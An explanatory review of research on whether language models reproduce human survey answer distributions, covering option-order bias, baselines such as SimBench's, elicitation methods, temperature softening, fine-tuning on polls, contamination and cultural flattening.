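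To remove the bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with the options in every possible order and averaged the answers. They limited this to 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and to 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. After this adjustment, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options on every question, whatever the model's size.

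Averaging over the order of the options can produce uniform answers from a model that strongly favors one option each time. Suppose a model gives letter A a probability of 0.8 whatever option it labels. It then answers "male" with a probability of 0.8 when that option comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, which averages to 0.5. The model's choice had nothing to do with the content of the options, so the even split is not evidence of a balanced view of the population.

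Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still generally more evenly spread than the census responses, and the extra variation didn't reliably bring them closer to the census. Instruction tuning clearly reduced the divergence only in the largest models, those above 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to the uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

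That count depends partly on the measure. The researchers used KL(Q||P), the direction of KL divergence that penalises a model for favouring rare answers. Suppose people split 95–5 on a question and a model splits 75–25. By total variation, the model is closer to the people (0.20) than to the uniform distribution (0.25). By KL(Q||P), it is closer to the uniform distribution (0.19 bits) than to the people (0.32 bits). GPT-4 might therefore have been closer to the census on more than six questions under another measure.

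A more basic objection is that a model has no particular basis for inferring the sex or income of an unnamed "person", so evenly spread answers might be sensible. The researchers partly addressed this by trying eight other prompts on the models with public weights. One named the survey, and another told the model to answer as if it lived in a US household. The results were very similar.

They then repeated the analysis on the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, using each dataset's original measure, so these results don't depend on Kullback–Leibler divergence. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost. Every model they tested was closer to the uniform distribution than to any of the roughly 60 US demographic groups or the similar number of national populations.

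### What this does to claims about whom models represent

If a model's answers are spread nearly evenly across the options, the groups that score closest to it are those whose own answers are most evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in both the census data and the opinion surveys. A group's alignment score rose roughly linearly with the entropy of its answers, and all the models aligned best with much the same groups. Differences between models that looked large in the original option order mostly disappeared after adjusting for option order.

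Evenly spread answers offer another explanation for some of OpinionQA's best-known results, besides the natural one that the best-matched groups wrote more of the training text. Base models best matched moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, whose answers are the closest to uniform within the categories of ideology, income and religion. The models poorly matched widowed people and those aged 65 or over, whose answers are the furthest from uniform within marital status and age. Models that spread their answers evenly would produce the same ranking even if they had learned nothing about any of these groups.

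The shift towards liberal, educated and wealthier respondents after training on human feedback needs another explanation, because those groups did not match the base models best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that letter and order biases could have caused it, but their evidence here is weaker. The three models that broke the entropy pattern on the US opinion surveys when the options stayed in their original order were Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models. Their initial training used the most computing power, which makes them the most similar to later systems.

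Because the raw ranking correlates with entropy, it can't show whether a model has information about a group. A fairer comparison would test whether the model scores better on each group than a uniform model does.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had models fill in the whole census questionnaire, one answer after another, to create artificial respondents. A simple classifier could tell these from real respondents with more than 90% accuracy. With equal numbers of each, that accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.8 between the two sets of completed questionnaires.

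### Newer models often spread their answers too little

A model that always gives the majority's answer scores better on groups with lower entropy, the opposite of the coin-flip model. Its total variation distance is the share of people who chose something else, which is 0.5 for a group that splits 50–50 and 0.1 for one that splits 90–10.

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* found this second pattern in GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers had the model answer 498 contentious questions from OpinionQA as a member of various US groups. The Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's answers grew as the entropy of people's answers rose. The researchers also tested, for each question, whether the model's answers and a group's answers could have come from the same distribution. The share of groups for which the model failed one version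 of this test rose from about 35% on the least divisive questions to nearly 100% on the most divisive. For every group, the model failed on at least three quarters of the questions.

Studies from 2026 mostly report that language models' answers vary too little. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, a model trained on data from social science experiments, and compares it with general-purpose models on 15 studies it had not seen. The average error in the response distributions was 0.0755 for Chiron and 0.1248 to 0.1638 for the other models. In one study, three leading general-purpose models gave the same answer every time within an experimental condition.

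Too little spread also distorts estimates of how much an experiment changed people's answers. Researchers often report this change as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. A model that gets the averages right but halves the spread therefore doubles Cohen's d. In the Chiron comparison, the average error in Cohen's d was 0.798 for the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and between 1.254 and 3.895 for the three leading models, which are more capable.

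*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found a smaller shortfall. The average variance of answers to 22 questions was 0.10 among people and 0.06 for a model that had not been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on earlier survey data raised the variance to 0.09. But a test for equal distributions still rejected the match on 21 of the 22 questions for one fine-tuned model and on all 22 for the other, compared with 20 for the original model. Such tests can detect fairly small differences when there are enough answers, so a rejection doesn't mean the match was poor. The result does show that a model's answers can vary about as much as people's but be distributed differently across the options.

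The score also depends on how researchers obtain Q. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the Jensen–Shannon divergence from Americans' answers to the General Social Survey was 0.056 to 0.090 when models gave single answers, but 0.011 to 0.023 when they stated percentages. The near-uniform answers of 2023 and the narrow answers of 2026 are therefore not fixed properties of language models. A score is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how spread out the model's answers were.

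### SimBench and the uniform baseline

SimBench addresses part of the problem, because a model that spreads its answers evenly earns no credit overall. Its datasets cover moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes as well as opinion polls. Hu and colleagues averaged each model's score over two sets of cases, one about broad populations and one about specific demographic groups, and the top score was 40.80.

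On the broad-population cases, the top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 67.2 on questions from OpinionQA, but −19.2 on ratings of jokes and −38.2 on a large set of dilemmas about whose lives a self-driving car should save. An informed but overconfident model can easily score below zero. In the earlier example, where people split 65–35, the model that identified the majority answer 75% of the time would score 100 × (1 − 0.325/0.15), or about −117.

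SimBench (Hu and colleagues) compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and grouped the questions by the entropy of people's answers. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as people became more divided, disappeared at about 80% of the maximum entropy, and became a loss beyond that. The correlation between entropy and the gain was −0.94.

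Their explanation relies on the two directions of Kullback–Leibler divergence. Initial training minimises the divergence from the training text to the model, which penalises a model for leaving out anything that occurs in the text. Training on human feedback uses the opposite direction, which lets a model concentrate on one highly rated answer. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning adds 6.46 points directly, probably because the model follows instructions better, and subtracts 1.74 points by reducing the entropy of the model's answers.

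This is plausible, but SimBench's dataset-wide baseline could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose a dataset has two questions, one splitting 50–50 and the other 90–10. A model that always predicts 50–50 has errors of 0 and 0.4. SimBench divides each error by this uniform baseline's average error, 0.2, so the model scores 100 on the divided question and −100 on the other. Its overall score is 0, as intended, but on divided questions alone it scores the same as a perfect simulator.

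Base models that give nearly even answers would share that advantage without preserving any real diversity of opinion. Most of the base models in SimBench beat the uniform baseline, so their answers carried some information about people, but the best of them scored only 15.90. The base and tuned models also differed in how their answers were collected, because Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models and asked tuned models for percentages. The finding that tuned models do worse on divisive questions is solid for these set-ups, but it is weaker evidence that base models capture how people disagree.

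### What a score of 40.80 means

The score compares how far people's answers are from the model's predictions with how far they are from a uniform distribution. It therefore can't establish what Hu and colleagues infer from the best model's score of 40.80, that the model's predictions are, on average, closer to a uniform distribution than to the human one. That claim also requires the distance between the model's predictions and the uniform distribution.

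Suppose people split 80–20, which is 0.30 from uniform. A model that is too cautious and gives 62–38 has an error of 0.18 and scores 40. It lies 0.12 from uniform, so the claim holds. A model that is too confident and gives 98–2 has the same error and score, but it lies 0.48 from uniform, so the claim fails.

The claim is true only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers are closer on average to the uniform distribution than to people's answers. Hu and colleagues report an average total variation distance from people of 0.191 for the model and 0.348 for the uniform distribution. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality (no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined), so the model's average distance from uniform must lie between 0.348 − 0.191 = 0.157 and 0.348 + 0.191 = 0.539. The claim requires a distance below 0.191, near the bottom of that range. Nearly all the model's predictions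 would then have to lie between the uniform distribution and the human answers, which is doubtful because instruction-tuned models tend to concentrate their answers.

A score above 50 means that a model's predictions are closer to people's answers than to uniform ones, because its error is then less than half of the uniform distribution's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed this threshold on OpinionQA, with a score of 67.2. For the benchmark as a whole, the safer claim is that the model removed about 40% of the error that a uniform guess would make. The two average distances above give 45%, and the published score is lower because SimBench uses a separate baseline for each dataset.

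The score of 40.80 is also old. It belongs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, but *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) still gave it in November 2026 as the result for the best current models. Newer models may well do better, because SimBench scores rose with model size and, across eight models, correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

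Results from other studies can't fill the gap. Grief-Albert and colleagues' distances for Claude Opus 4.6 would equal about 48 on SimBench's scale, but they come from 59 economics questions, and a model's score depends heavily on the topic. *BehaviorBench* (2026) includes newer models, but it uses different tasks and scores them with Wasserstein distance.

### A harder baseline

A model can easily beat a baseline of uniform answers when most people give the same answer. The marginal baseline, which ignores the details of each case and always returns the overall human shares, is harder to beat. If a model can't beat it, the model's score is not evidence that it can predict how people's answers change from case to case.

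*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this baseline with a Korean consumer survey from 2010. Fifty-two people in their twenties imagined shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift for one of three brands. They said whether they would buy, which brand and how many packs. The data had never been public, so the models had probably not seen them in training. Ten models answered as each of the 52 people, five times per promotion, and the researchers compared the models' answer distributions with the human ones.

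| Question | Distance | Best model | Marginal baseline | Uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy or not | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Which brand | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.014 | 0.074 | 0.109 |
| How many packs | Wasserstein | 1.467 | 0.641 | 4.623 |

No model beat the marginal baseline, a predictor that ignored the promotions, on quantity. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more than twice as far from the human answers as this baseline. Its distance would give a respectable score of 68 on a scale like SimBench's, where uniform answers score 0, but −129 if the marginal baseline were set at 0 instead.

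A uniform baseline can be very easy to beat, as the question about buying at all shows. People said they would buy about 95% of the time. Four models answered "yes" every time, and their divergence was only 0.025. The uniform baseline's divergence was 0.209, so a model that always gives the same answer would score 88.

Brand choice was the exception, with five of the ten models beating the marginal baseline. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also reproduced how brand shares changed between promotions, with a correlation of 0.96. The task was easier in one respect, because the prompts included each person's usual brand preferences. But the marginal baseline can't reproduce shifts between promotions, so the model did use relevant information about them.

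The models' main failure on quantity was again too little spread. Moon and colleagues added a baseline that gets the average number of packs exactly right for each promotion but assumes that everyone buys that number. Its Wasserstein distance was 2.665, four times the marginal baseline's. They write that every model fell between these two baselines, but in their figures two small models did worse than both, at 2.977 and 3.155. Qwen3-VL-8B had the smallest error of any model in the average number of packs, but three others were closer to the full distribution.

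Asking the models to reason first made the match worse. Averaged over all models and questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.264 without reasoning, 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with structured reasoning. Moon and colleagues suggest that reasoning commits a model to one justification and so narrows its answers. SimBench found no clear benefit from reasoning either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, from 40.80 to 39.46, when it could reason before answering.

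Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their survey favours the marginal baseline, because the promotions changed people's answers only modestly. If a promotion had doubled the number of packs people bought, a predictor that ignored promotions would have done much worse. The sample is also small and young. The marginal baseline uses the survey's own answers, which no model had, so researchers can compute it when checking a model against existing data but not when they want to replace a survey. A model that beats only the uniform baseline may have learned little more than which answer is common.

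## How can a score rise without the model representing people any better?

Gaming a score, in the broad sense, means raising it by more than the property it is meant to measure has improved. A researcher can do this without bad intent by switching to a better-scoring prompt, as easily as a company can by training on the test questions. One way is to make the distribution of answers more uniform, which can happen by accident when researchers average over the order of the options. A score can also rise because researchers collect the answers differently, adjust the probabilities afterwards, train the model on survey results or report only the most favourable comparison.

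### Collecting the answers differently

Researchers elicit a model's answer distribution in three main ways. The first is to read token probabilities, the chances the model gives to each answer letter as its next token (the small unit of text it produces at each step). The second is to sample answers, either by asking the question repeatedly or by having the model write a single string of answers, such as ABBBAABD. The third is to have the model write out percentages, which are called a verbalised distribution.

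Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared all three methods, beginning with a biased coin. They told GPT-4 the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip, so the token for heads should have had that probability. The token probabilities were far off, while a string of 30 simulated flips and a stated percentage both came much closer.

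They then had five models answer as members of particular groups. The questions were 100 contentious ones from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA and a new set about books, for which 346 people had rated how likely they were to read titles from a list of 235. The prompt either just named the group or also gave its real answers to five similar questions. These are the average total variation distances from the groups' answers for three of the models:

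| Elicitation method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.455 | 0.495 | 0.550 |
| String of 30 answers | 0.318 | 0.328 | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.229 |

A uniform distribution scored 0.363, so all three models did worse than uniform when measured by token probabilities and better when measured by stated percentages. The ranking also reversed: GPT-4 was the worst of the three by token probabilities and the best by stated percentages, though the model had not changed.

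Meister and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They measure it as the percentage by which the error grows when a model produces answers instead of describing them. The gap was 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Anthropic's Opus. These figures somewhat overstate the models' difficulty, because 30 answers are a small sample. Even 30 random draws from a group's real answers would differ from the group's full distribution by 0.115 on average.

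A newer experiment shows the same gap with separate calls to the model. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the same distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

Jang and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on 100 Pew questions from OpinionQA. When it answered as 100 different personas, the total variation distance between its combined answers and the public's was 0.46. A single request for percentages cut the distance to 0.22. The persona method did worse because the model hardly varied its answers. When asked the same question 50 times as the same persona, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. The choice of personas was not the problem, because drawing them from the people who had answered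 each question left the distance at 0.48.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to make this worse. Qwen2.5-7B's answers were on average 0.20 away from the requested distributions before this training and 0.54 away afterwards. The answers of a related model with extra training on code, but no instruction training, were 0.17 away.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that even powerful recent models can't reliably sample from a specified distribution, although they can convert random seeds they are given into that distribution. A researcher who needs simulated respondents can therefore ask the model for percentages and use ordinary software to draw from them at random.

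### Stating opinions and behaving

A model can score low on its token probabilities without being faulty. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that predicting an event and estimating its probability call for different outputs. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best prediction for every flip is "heads", but the right estimate of the chance of heads is 70%. Instruction training rewards a model for good single responses, so its token probabilities should concentrate on the best one. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants probabilities of real-world events should ask the model to state them.

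Whether that advice suits pluralistic alignment depends on the aim. Sorensen and colleagues define distributional pluralism by how often a model gives each answer. A model could correctly state Pew's 53%, 38% and 9% and still tell every user that it is more concerned than excited about AI. Its stated percentages would score 1, but it would have no distributional pluralism. The same percentages would be exactly right for a pollster who wants to estimate public opinion. They also come a little closer to Overton pluralism, since one reply mentions every answer, although it gives no reasons for any of them.

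*Speak vs. Know* measured how often the percentages a model assigns to survey answers disagree with its token probabilities. Three open models answered World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. On 37% of questions, the model assigned the largest percentage to an answer other than the one with the highest token probability, which is the answer it would normally give.

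Stated percentages still scored better on OpinionQA's scale, at 0.843 to 0.875 against 0.765 to 0.804 for token probabilities. But they were hardly better at identifying the most popular answer. With partial credit for near misses, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.791 for its top answer by stated percentage and 0.813 for its top answer by token probability, while the other two models did slightly better with stated percentages. The overall advantage came from how stated percentages were spread across the answers. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even answers, the entropy of people's answers was 0.77, compared with 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities and 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages. The stated percentages were therefore flatter than the real opinions.

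*Speak vs. Know* proposes mixing the two distributions. Averaged over six models and three datasets, the mixture agreed with the model's usual answer on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for stated percentages alone, but its total variation distance from people's answers was larger (0.338, compared with 0.288). Mongolia had ranked second among countries for one model because its answers were evenly spread, and with the mixture it dropped to tenth.

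The mixture is a better summary, but it doesn't change the answers users get. It also scores best on the paper's combined measure (agreement minus distance), which is unsurprising because the researchers chose the strength of the agreement constraint to maximise that measure. The more useful proposal is to publish the agreement rate next to the distance. A high distribution-matching score with low agreement would show that the model describes people better than it behaves like them.

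Some studies still confuse a model's knowledge of people with the opinions it gives users. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) ask whose opinions a model expresses when users put subjective questions to it. They measure this with stated percentages because Meister and colleagues had found that this method scored best. That finding is a good reason to use the method to test a model's knowledge of people, but a poor reason to use it to test how the model answers users.

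### Softening the output

A researcher can also leave the elicitation method alone and flatten the probabilities. The usual tool is temperature, a setting that controls how sharply a model prefers its favourite option. With temperature τ, each probability q(i) becomes

q(i)^(1/τ) / Σ q(j)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all the options. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and higher values bring the options closer together. The order of the options never changes.

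Suppose again that 60% of people agree, 30% are neutral and 10% disagree, and a model assigns these answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Its total variation distance is 0.30. A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, and the distance falls to 0.10. Now suppose another model reverses the order, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. The same temperature lowers its distance from 0.80 to 0.60. At very high temperatures the distance approaches 0.27, the value for a uniform distribution, even though the model still ranks the answers in exactly the wrong order.

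*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested how much softening could reduce the mean Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The distance was 0.22 for the unmodified model. A single temperature, fitted on the training questions and applied to every question, reduced it to 0.17. Fitting a separate temperature to each question reduced it to 0.11. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) gave 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions held back for testing.

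No one could achieve the 0.11 on a new survey, because fitting the temperature for a question requires the human answers to that question. On a two-option question, the fitted temperature can make the match perfect as long as the model gives the majority's answer the higher probability. For example, if people split 70–30 and the model's probabilities are 95–5, a temperature of about 3.5 turns them into 70–30.

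Jo writes that the fine-tuned model beats temperature scaling. It does beat a single temperature used for all questions, but not a temperature set separately for each question. The single temperature is the fair comparison, and changing that one number is enough to get 0.05 of the apparent 0.09 gain from fine-tuning, which is more than half.

Softening may also partly explain another of Jo's results. He fine-tuned the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested it on the others. Scores improved for nearly every combination, which he attributes to links between the topics. But a model that has only learned to spread its answers more would also improve on nearly every topic. The strongest transfers, such as from politics to trust in institutions, are better evidence of a link, because general softening wouldn't favour related topics.

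Larger models can gain even more from softening. Meister and colleagues again used the human answers to fit one temperature for each combination of dataset and prompting method, which cut GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273. Llama 3 70B improved only from 0.495 to 0.469. A high enough temperature should have brought Llama's distance down to 0.363, the uniform distribution's score, so either the search stopped too early or some options had no recorded probability to raise.

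A temperature that works in a calculation may not be available to users. Jang and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o gave one option more than a million times the probability of the next. Reducing that ratio to 70–30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

A simple test is to fit the original model's temperature on separate questions before comparing it with the improved model. Jang and colleagues go further in testing their own method, which randomly varies the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona description. The method cut the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. They acknowledge that almost any extra spread would have helped a model whose answers varied so little, so they ran three checks.

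Personas who leaned Democratic and those who leaned Republican gave detectably different answers on 33 of 50 questions, up from 27, whereas noise would have made the two parties' answers more alike. The gaps between the parties also correlated more strongly with the real gaps in Pew's data (0.68, up from 0.57) and pointed in the right direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%.

The last check was whether the answers had moved towards the model's own stated percentages or just towards uniform. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the new answers were 0.291 from the stated percentages and 0.360 from uniform. This is the weakest of the three checks, because stated percentages tend to be too close to uniform already. The party comparisons are more convincing, since we wouldn't expect random spread to reproduce the differences between Democrats and Republicans.

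### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning on survey results can teach a model something real about people, but it can also teach the model to reproduce the answers to a particular test. Results on questions and groups outside the training data show the difference.

The most thorough attempt with US data is *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), in which Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 groups. They trained four models to match each group's distribution, then tested them on about 500 OpinionQA questions from polls outside the training set and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Training minimised Kullback–Leibler divergence and the tests used Wasserstein distance, so the models were not trained directly on the test metric.

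| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best zero-shot prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Fresh sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row is the distance that chance alone would produce if pollsters drew another sample, so we can't expect any method to do much better. On OpinionQA, the fine-tuned model closed 57% of the gap between the uniform distribution and this limit, compared with 27% for the original model. The result on the second survey is more impressive because it shows that the models learned more than Pew's habits of wording.

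The gains also extended to new groups. Suh and colleagues found that fine-tuning closed an average of 46.7% of the gap between the original Llama 2 7B and the chance limit for groups in the training data, and 44.7% for four age groups that were not. A model that had only improved its general guess about Americans would also come closer to every age group, so these figures don't establish strong generalisation.

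To separate the two explanations, the researchers put the wrong group's name in the prompt. If a model uses the name, its answers should fit the named group best and fit other groups worse the more they differ from it. Across six levels of education, the fine-tuned model showed this pattern and the original model did not, even though the fine-tuning data covered only two of the levels. At least part of the improvement was therefore specific to the groups.

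Cao, Liu and colleagues ran a similar test across countries in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), with less encouraging results. They fine-tuned seven models on 150 World Values Survey questions and 46 countries, then tested them on new countries, new questions and both at once. As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. They scored the models using 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

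Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.613 before fine-tuning and 0.823 afterwards. With the wrong country in the prompt, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.786. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on naming the right country. Across all seven models, the wrong country lowered the score by only 0.015 to 0.037. (Cao and colleagues put the average drop at 16.7%, but the scores they report differ by about 3%.)

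The same model without instruction training started much higher, at 0.765, and ended at 0.812, so much of the instruct model's gain probably came from recovering the spread of answers that instruction training had removed. The rest of the gain that survives the wrong-country test may still have value. People in different countries often answer a question in similar ways, and a model that learns the usual pattern has learned something about people. But that pattern doesn't include how Kenyans differ from Peruvians, which a study of cultural representation would need.

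The fine-tuned Llama scored 0.88 to 0.89 when only the country was new, but about 0.78 whenever the question was new. When only the country was new, the model could take a shortcut, because it had already seen how dozens of other countries answered the same question. The models also predicted smaller differences between countries than the survey found, both before and after fine-tuning.

When researchers already have a few answers to the question they care about, an even simpler check is to see how closely those answers alone match the full results. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, took small random samples from five surveys and tried to recover the results of the full surveys. Prompting alone gave average Wasserstein distances of 0.81 to 0.95, and ordinary fine-tuning on the samples reduced them to between 0.119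 and 0.139. Reporting the shares in the small sample, without any language model, did about as well, at 0.135.

Huang and colleagues also tested a method that adds information about how answers change from one type of respondent to another, for example from rural to urban. It trains the model on these changes and uses them to correct the noisy figures for small groups. The distances fell to between 0.103 and 0.113. The method also beat ordinary fine-tuning on Cao and colleagues' new questions and countries, though its advantage was smaller when both the question and the country were new.

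Even when a model really does improve on new questions, its conversations with users may change little. Jo's fine-tuning on OpinionQA reduced the distance on test questions to 0.13. He then compared the model's open-ended replies with the original's, generating 100 replies to each of eight prompts, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible difference. The training had changed the probabilities of the answer letters but apparently little that a user would notice in conversation. Cao and colleagues likewise say that their models are suitable only for predicting survey answers, and do not claim that fine-tuning would make a general-purpose model less biased.

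Jo's OpinionQA model did worse than the original on most topics in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, perhaps because it had learned to spread its probability over answer letters even when only one answer is correct. A second model he fine-tuned, on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on MMLU but cut off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without punchlines. He links its shorter replies to training on very short answers, so the damage may come more from the format of the data than from matching a distribution.

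### Memorised polls

Polling organisations publish their results, and OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA have been public since 2023. The human answers may therefore be in a model's initial training data, and the model could easily repeat them when asked for percentages. Testers call this contamination. Recall is fine for a user who wants to know what a published poll found, but it doesn't help with questions nobody has asked before, where Suh and colleagues expect simulated answers to be most useful.

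Holding questions out of fine-tuning doesn't rule out recall of published survey results. Suh et al. and Cao et al. call a question unseen if it was absent from their own training data. The original model's pretraining data could still have included the results, and fine-tuning might partly teach the model to retrieve them.

Unpublished surveys, such as the Korean noodle study that Moon and colleagues used, give a cleaner test, as do polls conducted after a model's training data ended. If a model is much more accurate on old published questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, memorization is a likely reason. Shifts in opinion over time, such as the sharp rise in concern about AI among US adults under 30, can also help detect it. A model that gives Pew's 2024 figure whichever date the question names is probably relying on old information, although an estimate that wasn't memorized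 could be out of date for the same reason.

Outsiders can't tell whether contamination was accidental or deliberate. The fine-tuning and temperature experiments show that these methods work and that a company could use them to raise its score without much difficulty. They are not evidence that any developer has deliberately gamed the score, because the researchers openly explained what they had changed.

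### Choosing what to report

Selective reporting can raise a score without any change to the model. A researcher tries several prompts, measures and populations and publishes the combination that looks best.

The choice of prompt can determine whether a model scores better or worse than a uniform distribution. Suh and colleagues described groups to the original Llama 3 70B in three ways. On OpinionQA, a question-and-answer format gave a Wasserstein distance of 0.138, better than the uniform distribution's 0.178. Telling the model to answer as if it belonged to the group gave 0.209, worse than uniform.

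Picking the best prompt separately for each question favors the model even more. Suppose three prompts have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on each question, in an order that rotates from one question to the next. Each prompt averages 0.2, but picking the best one for each question gives an average of 0.1. Like fitting a temperature to each question, this uses the human answers to improve the prediction. Santurkar and colleagues made this kind of choice in their steering test. This doesn't undermine their conclusion that steering fell short, because it fell short even with this help, but the same procedure would be misleading in a paper that claimed success.

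Liu and colleagues compared eight models with Chinese respondents, using prompts in English and Chinese, with and without a description of the country, and with and without five real examples of Chinese opinion. The average score rose from 0.812 for the plain English prompt to 0.877 for the Chinese prompt with examples. DeepSeek-V3's score varied by 0.093 across prompts, from 0.795 to 0.888, while the best and worst of the eight models differed by 0.053 on the plain English prompt. Using different prompts for two models could therefore reverse their ranking. The examples give a model real information, so using them is legitimate if every model being compared gets them.

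Researchers have similar freedom in choosing a measure. Giarimpampa and colleagues published both of their conflicting measures, but a less careful paper could have reported only the more favorable one. Suh and colleagues found a sharper conflict when they tested Modular Pluralism, a method that combines several models, each trained on a different community's text. It reduced the error rate in predicting the most popular answer from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, much worse than that of a uniform distribution.

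The score depends just as much on the reference population. On Liu and colleagues' scale, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 against the United States and 0.786 against Egypt. A developer could quote the first figure as evidence that the model reflects human opinion. Even a high score for a country may be weak evidence that the model represents that country in particular. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.895 against Chile, but the average of all countries' answers was closer to Chile's than the model's answers were.

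Researchers can limit this freedom by fixing their choices before they see the results. Jang and colleagues selected their 100 OpinionQA questions using a rule they had registered in advance. Where several prompts or measures are reasonable, publishing all the scores lets readers check whether the headline figure is typical or the best of many.

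## What can a good overall match hide about groups and individuals?

Suppose a population consists of two equal groups. In the first, 80% of people favour an option, and in the second, 20% do, so half the population favours it. A model reverses these figures, giving the option 20% in the first group and 80% in the second. Its overall figure is still 50%, so its total variation distance from the population is 0, but the distance is 0.6 within each group.

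Wu and Bodhwani use this example to show that errors about different groups can cancel out. A population's share is the average of its groups' shares, weighted by size, and the model's overall error is the same weighted average of its errors about the groups. Here those errors are −0.6 and +0.6, which average to 0.

The overall total variation distance can never exceed the weighted average of the groups' distances, so a large overall distance means the model is wrong about at least one group. A small overall distance can still hide large errors, especially about minorities. If a group makes up 10% of the population and the model's distance for that group is 0.6, this adds 0.06 to the overall distance, or less if errors about other groups offset it.

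Researchers can score groups separately, as OpinionQA does and as SimBench does in one of its two sets of cases. But dividing respondents further leaves fewer in each group. With 30 people, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about 18 percentage points, so a poor score may be due more to the small sample than to the model. And unless the separate scores are nearly perfect, they don't show whether a model has made the groups too similar or too different.

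### Differences between countries

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured whether simulated countries differ from one another as much as real ones do. For each question, they average the countries' answer distributions, counting every country equally. They then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country and this average, and take the mean over all countries and questions. Cultural Divergence Preservation, or CDP, compares the result for simulated and real answers:

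CDP = divergence among simulated countries / divergence among real countries.

A value of 100% means the simulated countries are as far apart as the real ones. Chae and colleagues call lower values flattening and higher values caricature.

CDP percentages are easy to misread because Jensen–Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of a difference. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 20% in another agree with a statement, and a model gives 65% and 35%. The model preserves half the gap, 30 points out of 60, but its CDP is 23%.

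Chae and colleagues first tested, without a language model, how well ordinary distances detect flattening. They took real answers to six World Values Survey questions from Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States, and moved each country's distribution towards the average. Moving it 20% of the way reduced CDP to 62%, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers was about 0.001, or 0.5% of the median error they found in actual language models.

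On the World Values Survey, giving all six countries identical answers produced an error of 0.022. The median error for real models was 0.235, so erasing every difference between the countries produced only 9.3% as much error as a typical model. On a personality questionnaire covering three countries, the figure was 2.3%. Exaggerating the differences also produced little error. Making every country's deviation from the average 1.5 times as large raised CDP to 254% on the World Values Survey and 231% on the personality questionnaire, but the resulting errors were only 3.9% and 0.6% of the median.

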